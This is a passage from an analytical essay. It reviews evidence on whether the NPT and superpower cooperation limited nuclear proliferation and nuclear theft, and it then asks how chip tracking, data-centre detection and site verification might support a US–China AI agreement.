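| South Korea, 1975–76 | United States | Washington strained an alliance, and France gave up a sale | South Korea gave up the French plant |
| South Africa, 1977 | None, but it had close Western ties | Washington strained useful relations, and Moscow risked a spy | South Africa cancelled the test but built bombs |
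| Pakistan, 1981–90 | United States | Washington would have endangered its supply route to Afghanistan | Aid continued, and Pakistan developed the bomb |
| Consultations, from 1982 | Not applicable | Almost nothing | They continued through the worst years of the decade |

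## Did the treaty slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

Kennedy feared that ten states might have nuclear weapons by 1970. When the NPT took effect in March of that year, six had them: the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and, by most accounts, Israel. The total was therefore already four below Kennedy's figure before the treaty was in force. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea later acquired nuclear weapons, and South Africa dismantled its own, leaving nine nuclear-armed states today.

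Earlier forecasts were not much better. Matthew Fuhrmann quotes two of them in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*. In a May 1957 memorandum, the CIA predicted that France and Sweden would start weapons programmes, that West Germany was "almost certain" to follow France, that China and probably Japan would try within a decade, and that Israel might get the material in time. Of these six countries, only France, China and Israel built the bomb. A 1958 intelligence estimate said that a French or German decision to build weapons would put strong pressure on Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands to join in. France tested a weapon in 1960, but none of those three countries built one.

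Argentina, Brazil, Iraq, Libya, South Africa, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan all worked towards a bomb and then stopped, and there may be others. Longer lists include countries that only explored the idea, such as Switzerland and Australia. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up Soviet weapons left on their territory in 1991. Nearly a dozen countries started a weapons programme between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the political scientist.

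### Why the count proves little

Countries that did not want the bomb had the least reason to refuse the treaty. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 countries out of 100 want nuclear weapons and will try to build them whether or not they sign:

| | Signed | Stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Want the bomb | 4 | 16 |
| Don't want it | 76 | 4 |
| Share that tries to build it | 5% | 80% |

Members look far more restrained than outsiders, although the treaty has changed nobody's behaviour.

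*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes three types of treaty member. The first never wanted the bomb. The second wanted it but signed under pressure, and then found inspections and the threat of punishment too great an obstacle to building one. The third signed willingly, but a later government regretted it and could not leave without revealing its plans. The treaty restrains only the second and third types, and both have good reason to pose as the first.

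Some of the treaty's best-known successes fit the sceptical reading, because South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all decided to do without the bomb before joining. South Africa had already dismantled its bombs. Argentina and Brazil accepted inspection of all their nuclear plants in 1994, and Argentina then joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

### Comparing members with similar outsiders

Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke's *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007) looked separately at which states start weapons programmes and which end up with weapons. It found that treaty members were less likely to start a programme, but that the treaty had not deterred proliferation in the world as a whole. Of 13 statistical studies that CSIS lists, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

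Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with the selection problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). As CSIS explains it, their method had three steps:

1. Estimate how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, from characteristics that researchers can observe.
2. Pair each year that a country spent inside the treaty with a year that a very similar country spent outside it.
3. Compare how often the countries in each group pursued nuclear weapons.

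The estimated chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it, a nearly sixfold difference.

The pairs match only on what researchers can measure, though, and a government that secretly wants the bomb will try to look like one that doesn't. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite powerful to reverse their result. CSIS finds this reassuring and calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far. But wanting the bomb could be that powerful a factor, since hardly anything should matter more.

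The results differ partly because the studies handle selection differently and have so few cases to work with. Researchers disagree about when secret programmes began and ended, and changing a few dates can change a finding. The studies also measure different things. If the superpowers pressed every country that tried to build a bomb, whether or not it had signed the treaty, then non-members also held back, and comparing them with members understates the effect of the whole system. For this reason, Coe and Vaynman's theory of superpower collusion implies that the system substantially reduced proliferation.

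### Why members keep their word

In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* (2014), Jeffrey Kaplow, a political scientist at William & Mary, assumes that each member state will comply only if it expects enough others to. One state might need to expect 90 per cent compliance, another 60. Nobody can observe the true level, so states estimate it from how strict the inspections are and from the violations that come to light. If a state's estimate falls below its threshold, it cheats too.

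This wouldn't apply to every treaty. A government has no more reason to torture its own citizens when it learns of torture abroad, but it may well want a bomb when it learns that a neighbour has one. Kaplow tested the idea on data about violations of non-proliferation rules and reports strong evidence that a worse record of compliance led to more violations later.

Kaplow's book *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) uses statistical tests and declassified documents, and concludes that the treaty did slow proliferation. Its chapter *Membership* argues that, contrary to a common view, a stricter treaty can attract more members, because it reassures each country that the others will comply. The chapter's evidence comes from the ratification debates in Australia and Switzerland.

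The record only modestly supports Kaplow's view that one violation of the treaty leads to others. In the roundtable, Andrew Coe points out that the United States could still stop most other countries from getting the bomb after six had acquired it, so each new nuclear state cannot have tempted many others to follow. Even when the treaty was weakest, only six members were seeking nuclear weapons.

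Kaplow also finds that treaty membership is linked to latent capability, meaning the technology and skills a country could use to build a bomb if it chose to. Kaplow therefore warns in the book's *Conclusion* that confidence in the treaty could create a false sense of security. The number of nuclear-armed states can stay the same while more countries get closer to being able to build a weapon.

### The threat of sanctions

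Selection effects make the treaty look more effective than it is and sanctions look less effective. A country that fears sanctions never starts a programme, so sanctions fall mostly on countries that had already decided to put up with them. Fuhrmann compares this to judging a speed limit only by the drivers who get tickets. In Miller's data, American sanctions ended three of 22 programmes that were already running, and failed against South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

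Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, therefore looked at the countries that never started a weapons programme. He combined a worldwide sample for 1950 to 2000 with his own data on American sanctions. After Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made the threat of sanctions credible, countries that depended heavily on the United States became much less likely to start a weapons programme. South Korea and Taiwan, two of the cases where sanctions worked against an existing programme, had both started before those laws and not expected to be punished.

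American protection alone doesn't explain why the change came in the late 1970s. Countries that depend on the United States often have its protection too, which gives them less need for a bomb, but American troops and alliances were already in place before then. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is harder to rule out as an explanation because it began in the same years. Julia Macdonald argues in the roundtable that its effects are difficult to separate from those of American policy.

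### Other reasons to do without the bomb

Security guarantees probably explain much of why more countries didn't build nuclear weapons. West Germany, South Korea and Japan could all have pursued a bomb, but the United States had promised to defend them. Such promises have to be maintained. In April 2023 Washington agreed to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear planning and to send more visible forces, in return for a renewed pledge not to build nuclear weapons. Anderson and colleagues see this as the United States having to offer more for the same result. Guarantees can also alarm the protector's enemies and make them want a bomb. And they don't explain why Sweden, which had no defence treaty with anyone, didn't build one.

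Cost and usefulness also affect whether a country builds nuclear weapons. The weapons are of little use for most military purposes, and a country that pursues them has to pay for the programme and can lose trade and aid. A government that faces no serious threat may prefer to spend its money on other things.

Domestic politics best explains some of the reversals. Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear plants to each other after civilian governments replaced military rule. South Africa gave up its bombs as apartheid was ending. Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, complains that people who predict a cascade of new nuclear states pay too little attention to research on why countries gave up the bomb.

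Technical difficulty is another possible explanation. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that many later programmes failed because rulers interfered with their scientists and managed them badly. This may explain why Libya never built a bomb, but not why Sweden, West Germany and Japan didn't, since they had excellent engineers.

The treaty could also have played a part alongside any of these explanations. A country with a strong ally and little wish to spend the money might still build a bomb if it thought its neighbour was building one, and the treaty's inspections make that fear less likely. The treaty probably mattered most for undecided countries. It made little difference to those that never wanted the bomb, and it didn't stop the most determined.

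### How much credit belongs to the superpowers together?

No study cleanly separates the effect of joint action from that of American pressure, but the evidence for American pressure is much clearer. Miller's results depend specifically on ties to the United States, and they hold whether or not the statistical model accounts for NPT membership. Anderson and colleagues credit Washington with persuading or coercing West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan not to build nuclear weapons. Nobody has compiled a comparable list for Moscow, which did not even criticise India's 1974 test.

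Coe objects that Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which American officials knew might arm its own friends if an American ally got the bomb. Kennedy worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask Moscow for help with weapons. Later officials feared that a South Korean bomb would bring Soviet or Chinese weapons to North Korea.

Coe persuasively explains why the United States opposed proliferation everywhere, including among allies, but explains less about why particular countries gave in. Most likely, the two superpowers together wrote the rules and avoided undercutting each other, while the United States did most to stop individual countries. This matters for AI because Washington and Beijing each have partners that the other cannot easily influence, so pressure from only one of them would leave out much of the world.

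American pressure may also be weakening. Anderson and colleagues cite an index of the resources needed to fight a conventional war. On that index, the American share of world power fell from above 20 per cent in the 1960s to 13 per cent in 2016, when China's share was 23 per cent. Sanctions work only if the target believes that giving in will end them. Miller (2019) recommended giving prompt, meaningful relief and not withholding it over unrelated disputes.

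### North Korea leaves

North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn from the NPT. It first gave notice in 1993, suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, and agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in return for energy aid. That agreement collapsed in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea said it was leaving and had to give only one more day's notice. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

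Defenders of the treaty can still say, as CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* does, that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. This success is narrower than it sounds, because while they were members, North Korea built up its nuclear industry and Iraq hid its weapons programme.

### The 2026 conference and the war with Iran

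The treaty's eleventh review conference, held in New York in the spring of 2026, ended on 22 May without an agreed final document. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also ended without one. This time it was apparently because the United States insisted on references to Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). NPT News in Review's *Let Us Not Await the Ashes* (2026) quotes the disputed line: "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons."

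The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had written four drafts. When he asked for a purely procedural agreement on improving future reviews, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime."

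He may be right, but a failed conference changes none of the treaty's obligations, and experts have announced the treaty's decline many times. After the first review in 1975, the Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal wrote that many nations were giving up hope of stopping proliferation. The more worrying change is that Washington opposed Moscow and Beijing in the 2026 dispute. Their leaders promised a dialogue on proliferation that November, but this has not yet ended the division.

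The war itself is a more serious test of the treaty. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026, and American operations were still under way when Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) appeared in October. On 20 September an Iranian member of parliament, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, proposed an urgent bill to leave the treaty, saying that after two rounds of attacks membership brought Iran only harm. Iran was still a member on 23 November, but by then withdrawal bills were on parliament's register and another member of parliament, Ebrahim Azizi, said deputies were willing to pass them, according to Dmitry Tserkovny (2026) in the Russian magazine *Profil*.

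Other governments could draw opposite lessons from the war. Iran stayed in the treaty and was attacked, while North Korea left, built the bomb and was not attacked, which suggests that membership offers little protection. But a country that fears an Iranian bomb might be reassured that somebody will act against a suspected violator. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq raised the same problem, since Iraq was a member and its reactor was under IAEA inspection. The treaty survived and kept gaining members. However, a single raid is easier for the treaty to survive than a long war involving a country that drafted it.

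In September, the Egyptian news outlet Veto (2026) reported that another Iranian legislator, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, had said higher officials had ruled out withdrawal. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, because announcing a withdrawal, or even debating one in parliament, could bring further harm. By that reasoning, the treaty still deters Iran from leaving openly, but it gives other countries little assurance about what Iran might do in secret.

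## Did cooperation reach terrorists as well as states?

Iran's leaders can weigh the benefits of the NPT against its drawbacks, but a terrorist group signs no treaties and is hard to deter. Sanctions have little effect on people who already trade illegally, and threats of retaliation have little effect if the group holds no cities and its members are willing to die.

No terrorist group can make its own fissile material. It would have to steal some or buy it from a thief, and it would not need much. Defense One's *The US and Russia Should Never Have Stopped Cooperating* (2017) puts the amount for a crude 15-kiloton bomb at 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which is little more than a litre of metal. Governments therefore have to lock the material up at its source. IAEA safeguards check whether a state is diverting its own material, but they don't protect that material from theft.

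Each government can protect its own nuclear stocks without an agreement. But nuclear material stolen from a Russian store could be used to destroy an American city, so each government has a stake in how well the other protects its stocks.

### What they agreed as rivals

The superpowers first treated a stray nuclear bomb as a possible cause of war between them. If one had gone off in Moscow and nobody knew whose it was, Soviet leaders might have taken it for an American attack. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) does not mention terrorists, but it requires each side to tell the other at once, mainly by hotline, of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to war.

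The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which both superpowers signed in 1980, targeted theft. It sets levels of protection for civilian material in international transport and requires members to make stealing such material a crime. It required little for material in a country's own stores until members agreed to amend it in 2005, and it does not cover military stocks. Potter (2009) recalls that Sergey Kislyak, then a Soviet diplomat, wrote in 1985 that Moscow attached great importance to the convention.

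In 1983 President Reagan accepted a Pentagon proposal that the world's nations agree to consult after any nuclear incident involving terrorists, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984). In 1985 Washington and Moscow reached a narrower understanding that they would consult each other if an unauthorised group obtained a nuclear weapon.

The Senate committee also supported a plan for centres in Washington and Moscow, staffed day and night. Three of the five functions it suggested concerned third parties, including sharing information about groups that might be acquiring nuclear material. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, Blechman and Krepon (1986) hoped the two staffs would eventually plan together for nuclear threats from terrorists.

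The two governments agreed in 1987 to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, but used them mainly to pass on the notifications that arms control agreements required. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that Moscow was preoccupied with the threat of a direct conflict with the United States, while Americans also worried that a third party might start a war. Two decades later, Potter found that most Russian officials were more sceptical than Americans that terrorists could build even a crude bomb. Both governments still wanted to keep nuclear material away from terrorists.

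The centres did help on 11 September 2001. The Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the American centre to tell Moscow that US forces had gone on high alert and that the alert was not directed at Russia.

While they were rivals, the two governments agreed to warn and consult each other and accepted common rules for nuclear shipments, but neither let the other help guard its nuclear stores.

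### When the Soviet system stopped working

Soviet nuclear material had been fairly safe from thieves. Orlov (1997), in *Preventing the Threat of Nuclear Terrorism*, credits closed borders, political stability and total control over the people who worked with it. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist who worked on the problem in the Clinton White House, adds in the collection edited by Bidgood and Potter that nuclear workers were among the best-treated people in the country. Security measures at nuclear sites were mainly meant to keep American spies from learning secrets.

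Security at Soviet nuclear sites broke down in 1991. Some sites had holes in their fences, padlocks that a bolt cutter could open and no detectors to catch someone carrying uranium out in a briefcase. Building 116 at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow held enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, behind a fence overgrown with weeds. American intelligence agencies concluded that no nuclear facility in the former Soviet Union had adequate protection.

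Thefts soon followed. In 1992 a worker at a plant called Luch took 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, a little at a time over several months, and nobody noticed. In 1994 several kilograms of highly enriched uranium turned up in a parked car in Prague.

### The Nunn–Lugar programme

Senator Sam Nunn visited Moscow in September 1991, just after a failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, and came home convinced that the Soviet empire was finished and that its weapons were now a problem for both countries. *25 Years of Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Budjeryn, Saradzhyan and Tobey, 2017) reports that a Soviet deputy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, came to Washington the next month and urged Congress to spend $400 million on dismantling Soviet weapons.

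Nunn had to withdraw his first bill because so many members of Congress opposed aid to the Soviet Union. He then worked with a Republican senator, Richard Lugar, on a new version, which the Senate passed by 86 votes to 8. The law provided no new money, but it let the Pentagon take $400 million from other programmes to secure and destroy Soviet nuclear and chemical weapons.

Congress also required any country that received the aid to invest in destroying its own weapons, give up military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs, help Americans verify the destruction they paid for, and observe human rights. A confident superpower would hardly have accepted those conditions from its rival. Even in November 1991, the chief engineer of the Soviet directorate that guarded the warheads doubted that his country needed American help.

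The need for better security at Russian nuclear sites became harder to deny during the country's financial crisis of 1998–99. Some sites lost the electricity that ran their alarms because they had not paid the bill, and guards left their posts to look for food in the forest. The US Department of Energy sent backup generators, and winter uniforms so that the guards could patrol outside.

### How Americans got into secret sites

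In the first years Russia would not let Americans into any building that held plutonium or highly enriched uranium, even a civilian one. But the Americans needed to show Congress that Russia was using the money as agreed. In 1993 the two governments settled for demonstrating modern equipment at two sites that handled only low-enriched uranium, which can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment.

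Scientists found a way round this. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, already knew the heads of the Russian weapons laboratories through joint research. He proposed that American and Russian laboratories work together directly and buy Russian equipment where suitable. By December 1994 the laboratories had a new security system to show visitors at Building 116. US government spending on securing nuclear material in Russia rose from $2 million in 1994 to more than $100 million in 1997.

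Letting each side visit the other's sites also helped. In the summer of 1994 a Russian deputy minister inspected plutonium security at Hanford, and an American team then visited the plutonium store at Mayak, a huge plant in the Urals. Russian experts eventually saw nearly all the main sites of the American weapons complex.

Russia would never admit Americans to the plants that assembled its warheads, so the laboratories accepted photographs and records of the equipment's use as proof that Russian engineers had installed it. But around 1997 new managers at the Department of Energy decided to pay only for work that Americans could inspect in person. Russian experts had taken risks with their own security services by vouching for the Americans, who had now broken the arrangement. Work at the assembly plants stopped and never resumed. Matthew Bunn criticised the decision at the time, so he is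 not a neutral witness.

The next advance came from Byron Gardner, who led the American team helping the Russian navy protect its uranium fuel. In September 1998, without asking anyone in Washington, he met Admiral Nikolai Yurasov in a Moscow bar and suggested that they secure the navy's warheads too. Yurasov thought the idea too sensitive to discuss by telephone or email and said he would send only a yes or a no. Gardner eventually received an email saying "da", and then had to explain his offer to his own government.

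The Pentagon later agreed on a way to check work at warhead stores whose very locations were state secrets:

1. The two sides locked a camera in a box, under joint seal, some distance from the store.
2. During an audit they opened the box and gave the camera to a Russian officer.
3. The officer photographed the new fences and other equipment.
4. American auditors examined the photographs afterwards.

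For work inside buildings they could not enter, the Americans often gave the Russians a unique object to include in the photograph, so that nobody could pass off an old one as new.

Even with these methods, progress was slow. In 1997 the two militaries agreed on a "quick fix" for 50 warhead sites, but years later much of the fencing was still in warehouses. The programme secured less nuclear material in the two years after the attacks of September 2001 than in the two years before, although the attacks had given both countries a reason to move faster. Russia had terrorists of its own to fear. The Chechens who seized a Moscow theatre in 2002 had reportedly first considered the reactor at the Kurchatov Institute. The shared danger was obvious, but the two countries still had not settled who could visit which buildings.

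The deadlock lasted until George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin intervened. In 2005 American officials showed the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, satellite photographs of weaknesses in Russian nuclear security. The two presidents then agreed in Bratislava to finish the planned improvements by the end of 2008, and their countries largely did. Over more than twenty years, the two countries improved security at nearly 150 sites in Russia and at others in dozens of countries.

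Nobody can prove how many thefts this prevented. Police in Georgia and Moldova were still seizing weapons-grade material in 2010 and 2011, according to The Moscow Times (2013), though none of the seizures there since 2003 involved enough for a bomb. Some of that material may have left storage before the new fences went up.

### Removing uranium and diluting it

The safest way to protect nuclear material is to remove it. In 1994 American officials learned that a metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan still had highly enriched uranium from an abandoned Soviet submarine project. They feared that Iran or Iraq might get it. That autumn, 31 Americans worked twelve hours a day for four weeks to pack it into 448 containers (National Security Archive, 2014). Two air force transports then flew it to the United States.

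Accounts of the quantity differ slightly. A report by DTRA, the Pentagon agency for reducing such threats, gives about 2,200 kilograms of mixed material containing about 600 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* gives 581 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Frontline's *Project Sapphire* says it was enough for 25 bombs of the Hiroshima type. That works out at about 24 kilograms each, but the Hiroshima bomb used about 64, so there was enough for about nine copies of it.

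Russia's part in this was mainly to let it happen. By Kazakh accounts, Kazakhstan's president started the project with Russia's full knowledge.

Russia had a much larger part at Semipalatinsk, the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where old experiments had left plutonium in tunnels and metal containers. Scavengers were digging there for scrap. Only the Russians knew what had been left where, and some of the material could have revealed how they designed their weapons. They told Hecker because they already trusted him, but it still took years. In the mid-2000s, after several projects were complete, they disclosed that about 100 kilograms more plutonium remained, enough for a dozen bombs by the IAEA's measure. American, Russian and Kazakh experts finished the work in 2012.

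By far the largest quantity of material left Russian stocks through a sale. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia turned 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into reactor fuel over twenty years and sold it to the United States. That was enough uranium for 20,000 bombs at 25 kilograms each. Diluting uranium is simple. Mixing one kilogram enriched to 90 per cent with about 22 kilograms of natural uranium gives about 23 kilograms at 4.5 per cent, which suits a power reactor. Anyone who stole the fuel would need an enrichment plant to make a bomb from it.

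American power companies paid for the fuel, so the purchase had no net cost to taxpayers. For years the fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity. The deal still caused resentment. When the two sides signed the contract in January 1994, Mikhailov, by then Russia's atomic energy minister, suggested that the United States was exploiting Russia's situation. He said that the Cold War might be over, but the battle for uranium markets had become "a genuine hot war."

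### Rules for other countries

After 2001, Washington and Moscow also tried to get other governments to protect their nuclear material. Security Council Resolution 1540, passed unanimously in 2004, obliges every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, including by providing "appropriate effective" security for nuclear materials. It binds countries outside the NPT, such as India, Pakistan and Israel, but leaves open what counts as effective.

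In 2006 the United States and Russia launched the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism. They chaired it together, and 89 countries eventually joined. Matthew Bunn calls it a missed opportunity because it never gave much attention to physically protecting nuclear material and left that to separate deals between the United States and each country.

In 2002 the United States promised $10 billion over ten years to keep weapons and materials of mass destruction from spreading, and the other members of a new partnership launched by the Group of Eight promised to raise another $10 billion. Most of the money went to the former Soviet Union at first. The United States and Russia acted more like equals when writing the international rules than when working at Russia's storage sites, but the rules required much less of them.

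Most of the practical work therefore took place when Russia was weak and the United States was paying. Russia did not necessarily act only for the money. The navy's own commander asked for help, and Russian experts risked their careers to move projects along. But there would have been far fewer new fences without American money, and Russia would have admitted far fewer American visitors if it had not needed that money.

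### The end of the joint work

As Russia's economy recovered, its officials saw less reason to put up with the visits. The largest projects were complete, and access that no longer brought much money looked to them like "nuclear tourism". Many Russians also disliked their country being treated as too weak to look after its own weapons.

The two countries also had a long dispute over legal liability. The original 1992 agreement made Russia liable for anything that went wrong, even deliberate sabotage by an American. The National Academies' *Legal Obstacles and Opportunities* found that the impasse had significantly harmed cooperation. A narrower agreement replaced the old one in 2013, but Russia showed little interest in signing new contracts under it. Late that year the PIR Center, a Moscow institute that had once strongly supported the joint work, published a report saying that American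 assistance had achieved its aims and must end.

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, American sanctions halted cooperation on nuclear energy, which Russia valued, and Russia suspended most of the cooperation on nuclear security, which the United States valued. According to Budjeryn and colleagues, Russia told Washington in November 2014 that it would approve no new security projects for 2015. Russia also said it would boycott the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit. The Global Initiative paused its activities after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

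Russia's annexation of Crimea probably only hastened the end of the work inside Russia. The twice-yearly talks on proliferation in the 1980s had survived crises just as bad, but they did not involve American visits to Russian warhead storage sites, so they gave each side less to resent.

Some cooperation continued after 2014. Russia's nuclear regulator and a few institutes outside its state nuclear company kept working with the Americans, and the programme that returned highly enriched uranium to Russia from reactors abroad kept running. The communications line between the risk reduction centres was still open in 2023, and staff were testing it every two hours.

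The new equipment stayed in place too, and Russia has since spent its own money on security at some sites, but weaknesses remain. For instance, Russian rules require two people to enter a nuclear storage area together but not to stay together once inside. American security has also failed badly. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters broke into the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee, and Russia sent a diplomatic note offering to send expert advisers.

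### Sensitive sites in AI

Washington and Beijing could each tighten security at their own laboratories to stop terrorists from stealing a model's weights or getting a model's help with a pathogen, and neither would need the terrorists' agreement. But each would have difficulty convincing the other that it had done so. If either asked how the other's laboratories guard their networks and vet their staff, it would be asking for just what a spy would want to know.

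One partial answer, suggested by the sealed camera, is to prove that an agreed safeguard exists without showing what it protects. This is close to Knight and Singer's idea of discussing how to test AI models while keeping the findings secret. It would work less well for AI than for warheads, though, because a photograph can't show that a computer network is secure the way it can for a fence.

China is also unlikely to accept the kind of American help that Russia accepted in the 1990s, since it does not need the money to protect its laboratories. Matthew Bunn thinks countries such as China are far more likely to join a partnership of leading nuclear states than a programme that treats them as needing help. For AI, that would probably mean reciprocal visits, with each side paying its own costs. Otherwise, the closest precedents are the modest measures the superpowers agreed on as rivals: prompt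 warnings, common rules that each country enforces at home, and a communication line that is always staffed.

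## Does AI have anything that can be withheld and counted?

Governments could control fissile material because few plants made it, no bomb worked without it, and stealing it reduced the owner's stock. Nothing in AI has all three properties. Advanced chips come closest, but controlling them becomes less effective each year as developers learn to do more with fewer. Trained models are much harder to control because a thief can copy them without removing the original.

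### Chips

Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips, which analysts often count as equivalents of Nvidia's H100. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows that the supply depends on a few companies. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new chip from the factory to its data centre, and halt production if tracking failed. They don't expect anyone to be able to build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years.

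The bottleneck in chip production is real, but most of it lies outside the United States and China. TSMC is Taiwanese, two of the memory makers are South Korean and ASML is Dutch. In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union controlled their own enrichment plants. A chip regime would depend on Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. China, which is trying to build its own supply, would have to trust all three.

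Counting the chips that already exist is harder than tracking new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace much of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that about 20,000 H100s could train a model using 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in two years. Two of the treaties researchers have proposed would ban training above that amount. A million chips is about 50 times the number needed for one such run, though the untraced chips vary in power and most probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide.

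Smuggling makes AI chips harder to count. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. So wide a range suggests that nobody is keeping good records. Chips are also not radioactive, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, so customs officers can't find them with radiation detectors as they can plutonium.

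Most of the world's AI computing power is in the two countries that would make the agreement. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that the United States has 72 per cent of the capacity installed since 2022 and China has about 10 per cent, which leaves about 18 per cent elsewhere. New capacity is doubling every nine months. If that rate and the shares stay the same, in three years other countries will be adding 16 times as much each year as they are now.

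### Finding the data centres

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program for spotting data centres in satellite images that found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

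Parshall's 20,000-chip run would draw about 32 megawatts, so a satellite would probably find it if the owner had not hidden it. But better algorithms now cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. Parshall also gives a slower rate, an improvement of 50 per cent a year, for a world in which a treaty restricts AI research. Applied to the same model, the two rates work out like this:

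| Years later | Chips and power at today's rate | Chips and power if a treaty slows research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 (32 MW) | 20,000 (32 MW) |
| 1 | 6,700 (11 MW) | 13,300 (21 MW) |
| 2 | 2,200 (3.6 MW) | 8,900 (14 MW) |
| 3 | 740 (1.2 MW) | 5,900 (9.5 MW) |

At today's rate of progress, it would take about a year for the training run to shrink to the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. If research were restricted, it would take nearly three years. Both times could be shorter because newer chips use less power for the same work.

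The cost falls even faster, because chips deliver about 1.37 times as much computing per dollar each year as the year before. Together the two trends cut the cost of training a model of fixed capability to about a quarter each year. A model that costs $100 million to train now would cost about $24 million in a year and $1.4 million in three. A model that a state can afford to train now could therefore be affordable to a successful criminal gang in three years.

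Electricity records might reveal sites that satellites miss. Parshall looks at groups of only 16 chips, because someone could link many such groups over the internet to train one large model. Each group draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Few businesses use power so steadily. In one sample of 796 buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts, only six came close. The power company in British Columbia has already used electricity records to find cannabis growers who were stealing power at sites of about this size. It combined readings from its lines and meters, and cut the thefts by more than 80 per cent.

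Someone who puts the chips behind a factory's electricity meter is much harder to catch. Inspectors would have to visit some of the sites that could host them, and Parshall finds that in many scenarios this would take about 30,000 visits a year in the United States, roughly as many as the country's workplace-safety agency makes. A government could feasibly do this on its own territory, but it would be remarkable for China to let American inspectors do it there, or for either country to ask it of Brazil.

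### Checking what a declared site is doing

If a government declares a data centre, inspectors have several ways to check what it does with the chips:

- **Watching the building.** Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest cameras to show that nobody moves the chips, and checks of the building against its plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to rule out hidden rooms.
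- **Measuring power.** A site's electricity use may show whether it is training a model or running one for customers.
- **Repeating some of the work.** Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe rerunning part of a declared computation to confirm that it took place as the operator stated.
- **Slowing the connections.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, would allow limits on how fast chips exchange data, which helps to separate permitted use from prohibited training.

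Koopmanschap and Barten judge that continuous inspection could prevent violations at declared sites, because inspectors can always cut the power if other methods leave them in doubt. Their analysis does not cover the legal and commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. These are large omissions, since American and Russian laboratories took years to agree on a procedure for photographing a fence.

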